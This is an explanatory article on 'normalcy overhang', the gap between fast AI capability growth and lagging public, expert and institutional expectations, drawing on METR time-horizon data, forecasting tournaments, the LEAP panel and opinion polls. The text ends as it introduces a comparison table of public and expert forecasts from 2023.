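# Normalcy overhang: how public expectations and institutions lag behind AI progress

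## What normalcy overhang means

Normalcy overhang is the gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or will soon do, and what people expect and institutions plan for. The gap grows when AI systems improve quickly while households, firms and governments go on planning for a world much like the recent past, and it can close suddenly. The phrase has no settled source or standard definition, but others have described much the same situation. In his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted organisations that "explore the future" with a wider world in "retreat from the present".

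For example, on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Ten weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had returned from several weeks off for his wedding, during which he had used AI only for searching and for creative work such as a seating chart. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), he called the technology "still a rounding error in everyday life".

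Progress at the end of 2026 is fast and uneven. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing since October 2025 about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half (uncertainty range: 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

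In a survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026), 5% of US workers thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff thought so about their own work. This difference suggests a normalcy overhang but doesn't measure one, because an overhang is a gap between expectations and the facts, and the difference doesn't show which group's expectations are more accurate. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since much of the work at Anthropic is writing software, which AI does well.

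### Three lags and a stored gap

Three delays can contribute to the gap. One is expectation lag, the time between a change in AI capability and the matching change in what people believe or forecast. It affects insiders too. Clark was on paternity leave from November 2025 to late February 2026. He had tried Anthropic's newest model at home and knew it was good, but he had not grasped that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and now spent their days managing the model's work.

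Action lag is the time between believing that something has changed and altering plans, spending or votes because of it. Institutional lag is the time a government, court, school or firm takes to change its rules and routines after the facts have changed. One person's total delay is their expectation lag plus their action lag. Institutional lag already includes the time an organisation's leaders take to notice the change, so adding all three lags would count some of the delay twice.

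An overhang is the size of the gap that builds up during a lag. The word comes from an older term in writing about AI risk, "hardware overhang". Suppose that computer chips grow cheaper and more plentiful for years while nobody knows how to write a program that makes full use of them. Once somebody writes one, it can immediately run on all the hardware that had been underused, so AI ability jumps suddenly instead of rising gradually.

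Normalcy overhang is a backlog of adjustments that people have not yet made to AI progress. If a striking event persuades many of them in the same month, they may quickly make several years' worth of changes to careers, investments and laws. Clark has this in mind when he compares the present with societies that acted too late on the exponential spread of Covid-19. The claim that the gap between expectations and AI progress will close suddenly needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the gap exists. A population that always stayed exactly one year behind, revising its views a little every month, would have a permanent gap but never adjust suddenly. If AI stopped improving, expectations would catch up without a sudden change.

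### How a fixed delay produces a growing error

Measuring the gap requires a measure of AI ability. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

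The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

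Suppose AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and people's expectations match the ability it had *L* months ago. Ability has doubled *L*/*d* times since then, so expectations are too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a lag of 12 months, the factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, if ability doubles every seven months, and 2^3, or 8, if it doubles every four.

| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
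|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The gap can therefore widen even if people learn as quickly as before. To keep their error at a factor of 3.3 while the doubling time fell from seven months to four, people would have to cut their lag from twelve months to just under seven. Even at a steady doubling time, the gap grows in absolute terms. With a doubling time of seven months, someone a year behind thinks AI can manage 18-minute tasks when it can manage one-hour tasks, and five-hour tasks when it can manage sixteen-hour ones. The ratio stays the same, but the shortfall grows from 42 minutes to 11 hours.

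A person can also know exactly what AI can do today and still underestimate what it will do later by assuming the old pace of progress. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in a year. A forecaster who assumes it doubles every seven will predict about 3.3-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of about 2.4. Professionals make similar errors, and Cotra (2026) acknowledged one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, less than two months after publishing a forecast.

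The reliability of these factors depends mostly on the doubling time, because an error that changes every horizon by the same proportion cancels out of the ratio. The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR enlarged and revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the error caused by a one-year lag from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9.

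Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An eightfold error in task length may therefore correspond to a large or a small error about how capable the system is. METR also regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable on this task set, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

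Benchmark scores also don't directly measure AI's effect on the world. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every eight-hour job. Its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, come mainly from software and related fields, and have results that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score by formula. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, not directly from METR's measurements, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. The direction of the difference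 is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Someone whose estimate of the benchmark horizon is eight times too low may therefore be much closer to correct about what AI can do in an actual workplace.

### Neighbouring ideas

The oldest related concept is cultural lag, a term the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in *Social Change* (1922) for the delay between a change in material conditions, usually an invention, and the change in laws and customs that it calls for. One of his examples was industrial injury. Factory machinery maimed workers for decades before American states passed workers' compensation laws, mostly after 1910. Institutional lag is essentially Ogburn's idea applied to AI. Normalcy overhang also covers people's private expectations, takes into account abilities that AI will soon have, and allows for a sudden correction, whereas Ogburn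 mostly described a long maladjustment.

Adoption lag, or diffusion lag, is the time between a technology's invention and its widespread productive use. Lambert places AI in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion. That could be true even if there were no normalcy overhang, because the overhang depends on what people assume, not on what they have installed. A hospital that waits for a trial to finish before using a diagnostic system is adopting slowly, perhaps wisely. If it also commits to a fifteen-year staffing plan that assumes no such system will ever arrive, it has an overhang too. The distinction matters for the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who count even electricity and the internet as "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

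Capability overhang is ability that AI systems already have but that users have not yet found or put to use. Clark, for example, pointed a model at the archive of his newsletter and asked for graphs of AI progress, then on a whim asked for twenty more. The model read a few hundred papers and produced the graphs in minutes, a job that would have taken him weeks. Presumably it could have done so the day before, when he had not thought to ask. Finding such uses is one way for people to revise their expectations, but closing the capability overhang does not always close the normalcy overhang. An expert user might get everything out of today's model and still plan a career on the assumption that next year's will be no better.

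Normalcy bias, a term from the study of disasters, is the tendency to read signs of danger as ordinary and carry on as usual. It can cause an overhang, but an overhang can also develop without any bias, because news travels slowly or a budget is fixed until next year.

### Four people

A woman who has not heard that AI solved the Riemann hypothesis has an expectation lag. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported the news to a general audience within three days. Whether she adds to the overhang depends on whether she bases any decisions on her outdated beliefs. Lambert doubted that many Americans would care about OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics, and for most of them, not caring does no harm. If the woman is retired, her view of AI can be years out of date without affecting her plans. If she is about to borrow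 money for a four-year degree in a field where AI is improving quickly, the same ignorance puts that money at risk. The definition should therefore count only expectations that some decision depends on.

The second person believes the news and changes nothing. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes someone who reads that a senior safety researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to summarise a document. This is action lag only if his belief gives him a reason to act differently. Jiao (2026), in *Elegy for What’s Left of the Normal*, writes as a student who expects enormous change and still goes to class, visits a museum and talks to a professor in office hours. A student has little influence over the course of AI, and finishing a degree may be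 the best choice under most of the futures she can imagine. Outward calm is therefore weak evidence of an overhang. Better evidence would be a decision that someone admits is wrong given their own forecast, such as a voter's decision not to ask candidates about AI despite ranking it among the greatest dangers.

A manager who believes the news about AI but cannot reorganise her firm has no expectation lag and, personally, no action lag. She has rewritten her proposals, and they are waiting for a budget round, a union agreement and a new computer system. Her firm has an institutional lag, which belongs in the definition because the firm's plans are still based on the old facts, however well she understands the new ones. If the board instead adopted a realistic five-year timetable that allowed for better AI each year, the firm would be just as slow but would no longer have an overhang. In *The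 missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect delays of this sort to determine the pace of social change more than progress in AI itself does. Anthropic is an extreme case of the opposite, since its staff, by Clark's account, sometimes change roles several times a year.

The fourth person expects too much. He has seen METR's chart, takes a horizon of many hours to mean that AI can replace an experienced employee, and stops hiring. If Naam's comparison is even roughly right, this person's error is larger than that of most people who have never seen the chart. It is also in the opposite direction from the one normalcy overhang describes, in which expectations and plans mostly fall short of AI's progress. If people like him were as common as people like the first three, it would be more accurate to say that people are confused about AI, and there would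 be no built-up adjustment still to come. The idea would also be weakened if plans modelled on the recent past kept turning out well because effects outside the benchmarks arrived slowly. And the gap would stop widening if people learned faster as AI sped up. For example, someone whose lag always equals the doubling time (seven months when ability doubles every seven, four when it doubles every four) is never wrong by more than a factor of two.

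## How forecasts compared with actual AI progress

Several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022. Many of these can now be checked against what happened, and most of those were too low. That alone does not show an expectation lag, because even a forecaster who takes in all the news immediately will often be wrong about the future. A more specific sign of slow updating is a series of revisions in the same direction, since a forecaster who can foresee the next upward revision should make it now. Another is a forecast that departs from a well-known trend for no apparent reason, or that does worse than forecasts others made from the same information.

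### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

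Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. They had assigned these probabilities to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks: 9.3% (superforecasters) and 21.4% (experts) for MATH, which tests competition mathematics; 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects; and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

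These four misses overlap as evidence because they all resulted from much the same advance in language models. A forecaster who failed to foresee that advance would have been wrong on all four. The participants gave their forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the results can't show how quickly they learned afterwards.

The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not assume that technology in general would stand still. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Errors in both directions are stronger evidence that new technology is hard to predict than that forecasters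 have a general bias towards the status quo.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and predicting little change works well on such questions. A good record in forecasting tournaments may partly reflect a habit of expecting little change, which could be why superforecasters did worse than experts on AI questions while matching them overall. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still did not beat extending the trend.

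### The LEAP panel

Researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly to see how fast they change their minds. The institute has done so since June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run through 2028. The panel includes more than 300 experts (computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research rather than a random sample, and the institute reweighted it to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for traits such as age or education, but probably not for curiosity about the future, so the panel's public forecasts may be better informed than those of most Americans.

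In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, a 10-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. The table gives the main results from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

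| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 | 7.18 |
| Expected level by 2040, asked in April–May 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| Change | +0.39 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 (median) | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI completes 8-hour tasks at 80% success (median) | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

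Superforecasters changed their forecasts most, closing about half of their gap with the experts. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81. Individual changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out in these averages. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Nobody will know before 2040 which answers were right. The public's small rise is consistent with an expectation lag, but also with people following the news closely and doubting that more capable models would change society much.

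The time-horizon questions allow a quicker check. When the survey opened, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and come within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

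Some of LEAP's other questions are harder to interpret because they ask panellists to predict the panel's own later opinion. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that events best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected. A similar question in the eighth wave concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expected that agreement in 2050.

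### Forecasts scored in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wide range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since advances they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

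Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecasts for both benchmarks had been higher than most of the panel's. His other three formal forecasts were within his stated ranges or on course to be.

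He gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be much closer to a high score than it appears.

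The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were surveyed in December 2024 about when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the order of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. In 2025, LEAP's experts were more optimistic than the surveyed researchers, giving a median chance of 60% that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, correctly predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

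Nearly everyone made the same error, including people who constantly revised their forecasts, so slow learning explains little of it. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in 2024 there was little evidence about how large it would be.

Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks, because customers pay only for what they think is worth having. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on economic growth or employment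 by now.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes underestimates look more common than they are, because a model can pass a December forecast in July, but a shortfall can't be confirmed until December. Todd wrote in October, so the distortion is small for forecasts about the end of 2026. The FrontierMath scores were too far ahead of his forecast for the distortion to matter.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

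The February measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She thought it implausible that, after ten more months of such progress, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. METR's present tasks are too short to confirm her new figure of 100 hours. Cotra also wondered whether the measure would still mean much for tasks that long, since teams can usually split a month's work into shorter pieces. Her correction is therefore good evidence that the January forecast was too low, but weaker evidence that the 100-hour figure is right.

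### Forecasts that were right or too high

One group of forecasters did well. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its X followers and newsletter readers to predict where AI would be at the end of that year, and 421 people responded. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, two decades before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The table's starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

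| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
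| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. So people don't always underestimate AI progress, at least when forecasting a year ahead. These respondents were unusually interested in AI, however, and about two-thirds of them answered after the announcement of o3, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and allowed for that surprise in their forecasts.

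Respondents were less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but the company did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

Respondents followed AI closely and predicted its abilities fairly well, but they overestimated how quickly the public would notice its progress. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. This share is a crude measure of awareness, since someone can worry about AI and still name the cost of living first, so opinion polls give a fuller picture.

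People's long-term views had little bearing on the accuracy of their short-term forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was also uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so someone who was right about this year's benchmarks may still be wrong about 2040.

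Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon was doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but much less than those arguments predicted. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 then gave reason not to rule out very fast progress.

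### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

All these comparisons depend on benchmark scores being informative about real work. Naam argues that they are much less informative than forecasters think, because test designers favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He also compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. By 1 September 2026, the leading model's 80% horizon, estimated from benchmarks, was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If he is right, the people who most overestimated AI were those who applied the trend in METR's chart to workplace tasks.

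METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the 177-fold gap is well within the range it expects. It has also found that time horizons in other fields start from different levels but follow similar exponential trends. Slow growth in time horizons on real work would be a stronger objection to the forecasts than a low starting point.

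OpenAI's own data on growth are mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finished OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on the shorter ones, so the task length they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months.

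Estimated growth is much slower at 80% success. Fitting a curve of METR's type to the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. For October, the same method gives about 2 hours 10 minutes and 16 minutes, so the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. This calculation is rough, since two points fix the whole curve and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover. But the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and it would explain how he can find slow growth in data that also show fast improvement. Agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but not much more reliable on short ones.

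The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in ability. The figures also leave out successes that needed help. According to an earlier OpenAI post reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

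Evidence from other companies is inconclusive. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. METR, by contrast, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't check most of the basis for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

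How much outdated expectations matter to a firm depends on how reliable its work requires agents to be. A firm whose staff check everything an agent produces can benefit from agents even on tasks at the 50% horizon, where they succeed half the time. If it made a plan in March based on what agents could do then, that plan would have been badly out of date by October. A firm that needs agents to work unsupervised may have lost little by assuming that nothing had changed.

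### Slow updating or a hard problem

The revenue forecast in the AI Digest's survey was too low partly because its starting figure was out of date and partly because respondents underestimated growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have led to about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected roughly twofold or threefold growth.

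LEAP's time-horizon answers show slow updating more clearly. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date was 2030, which would require the doubling time to lengthen to between two and a half and three years. The public's answers, 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, imply a doubling time of more than seven years.

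Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, can't account for all of this. Even if the horizon grew by the same number of minutes each month, the experts' short-term forecast would imply a horizon of eight hours in 2028, and the public's would imply one in 2029. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, or may have doubted that METR could measure such a long horizon. But METR's data since 2019 contain no slowdown as large as the long-term forecasts require. The figures are also group medians for two separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view. Still, the simplest explanation is that many panellists updated their expectations for the coming months to reflect recent progress but left their expectations for the next decade mostly unchanged.

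The AI Digest's respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. More than half a year later, most LEAP panellists predicted less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of its public expected AI to have more or less mastered the benchmark by 2030. The panel's error was probably avoidable, since an earlier group had predicted the score correctly with less information. However, this comparison covers only one benchmark, the two surveys may have given respondents different starting scores, and AI enthusiasts will sometimes be right simply because they always guess high.

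Cotra made a different kind of error. She had come third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, knew METR's data well, and corrected herself within two months, so her expectation lag was about as short as anyone's can be. In January she had started from the long-run trend and added a little in case the recent, faster pace continued, much as Todd had done a year earlier. That is a sensible way to treat a few months of unusual data, but it produces forecasts that are too low every time while progress keeps accelerating. She acknowledges with the "again" in her title that she had made this error before. Relying wholly on the newest trend is also risky. A forecaster who assumed the fast case at the start of 2025 would have overestimated GPT-5's time horizon by a factor of three and a half.

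## What the public believes about AI and whether it acts on it

Opinion polls reach the general public, whereas forecasting panels consist of people who have agreed to think about AI. But pollsters often treat four things as one: what people know about AI's present abilities, when they expect it to do more, how much it worries them, and whether they have changed any plans because of it. Someone can worry a great deal about AI without knowing that it can write software, or expect superhuman machines within five years and still take out a thirty-year mortgage. Out-of-date knowledge and expectations point to expectation lag, and worry that changes no plans may point to action lag.

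### What people know about current AI

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 48% had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *What do Americans think AI is?* that this share rose by seven points a year until 2025 and then by only one. The slowdown may not be real, because Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026. About half of adults did not use chatbots, so they know AI mainly from the news, other people and products with AI built in. When asked which technology AI first brought to mind, about three in ten respondents named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

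People can hear a lot about AI without knowing much about it. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues quizzed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, with a reward for correct answers (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They asked how language models such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers: prediction techniques (the correct one), a fixed set of rules, or a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Only 24% chose correctly, less than the third expected from random guessing, so respondents were probably more likely to have a wrong idea than no idea. This is weak evidence on whether people underestimate AI, since someone who thinks that a chatbot copies the brain may well overrate it. Most respondents also overestimated how many industrial robots their country had.

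In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US citizens whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person. In response, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. On questions that need complex reasoning, 33% rated AI above people and 28% below. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI thinks better than the average computer programmer.

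About three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In a blog post about them, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them, a problem in Ramsey theory, solved in his lifetime. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). By the end of November, AI had helped solve two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

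The 29% weren't necessarily out of date, because "thinking" covers more than mathematics. Even within mathematics, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI was not yet better than all humans at every aspect, because a machine that was, working so much faster than people, would have produced a flood of results. Respondents also used YouGov's question to express other feelings. They rated AI above the average Democrat by 13 points and above the average Republican by 15, but above the average human by only 4. Nearly all Americans belong to or lean towards one of the parties, so these answers can't all be estimates of what AI can do.

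YouGov asked about mathematics again on 21 November, the day after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, which AI had already done several times that year. Because the question is about the future, someone who had read about the proof and someone who had heard nothing but was guessing about the 2040s could both answer yes. A better test of knowledge would list specific achievements, including some that haven't happened, and ask whether each one has.

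People could also hear about these results in the news without learning much about AI's ability. The Associated Press report *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) had a headline about a man who had used AI, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Two months earlier, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, had told American public radio's audience that mathematicians were learning little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Both reports were fair, but a casual reader could conclude from the first that AI is a useful tool for experts, and from the second that the result did not matter.

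### When people expect AI to do more

In 2023 the US public appeared to expect powerful AI much sooner than experts did, which doesn't fit the idea that the public simply lags behind them. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which uses samples chosen to match the US adult population. Between May and July 2023 it asked 1,099 people when three kinds of AI would arrive. The table compares their median answers with two sets of expert forecasts from the same year. One comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The other comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences.

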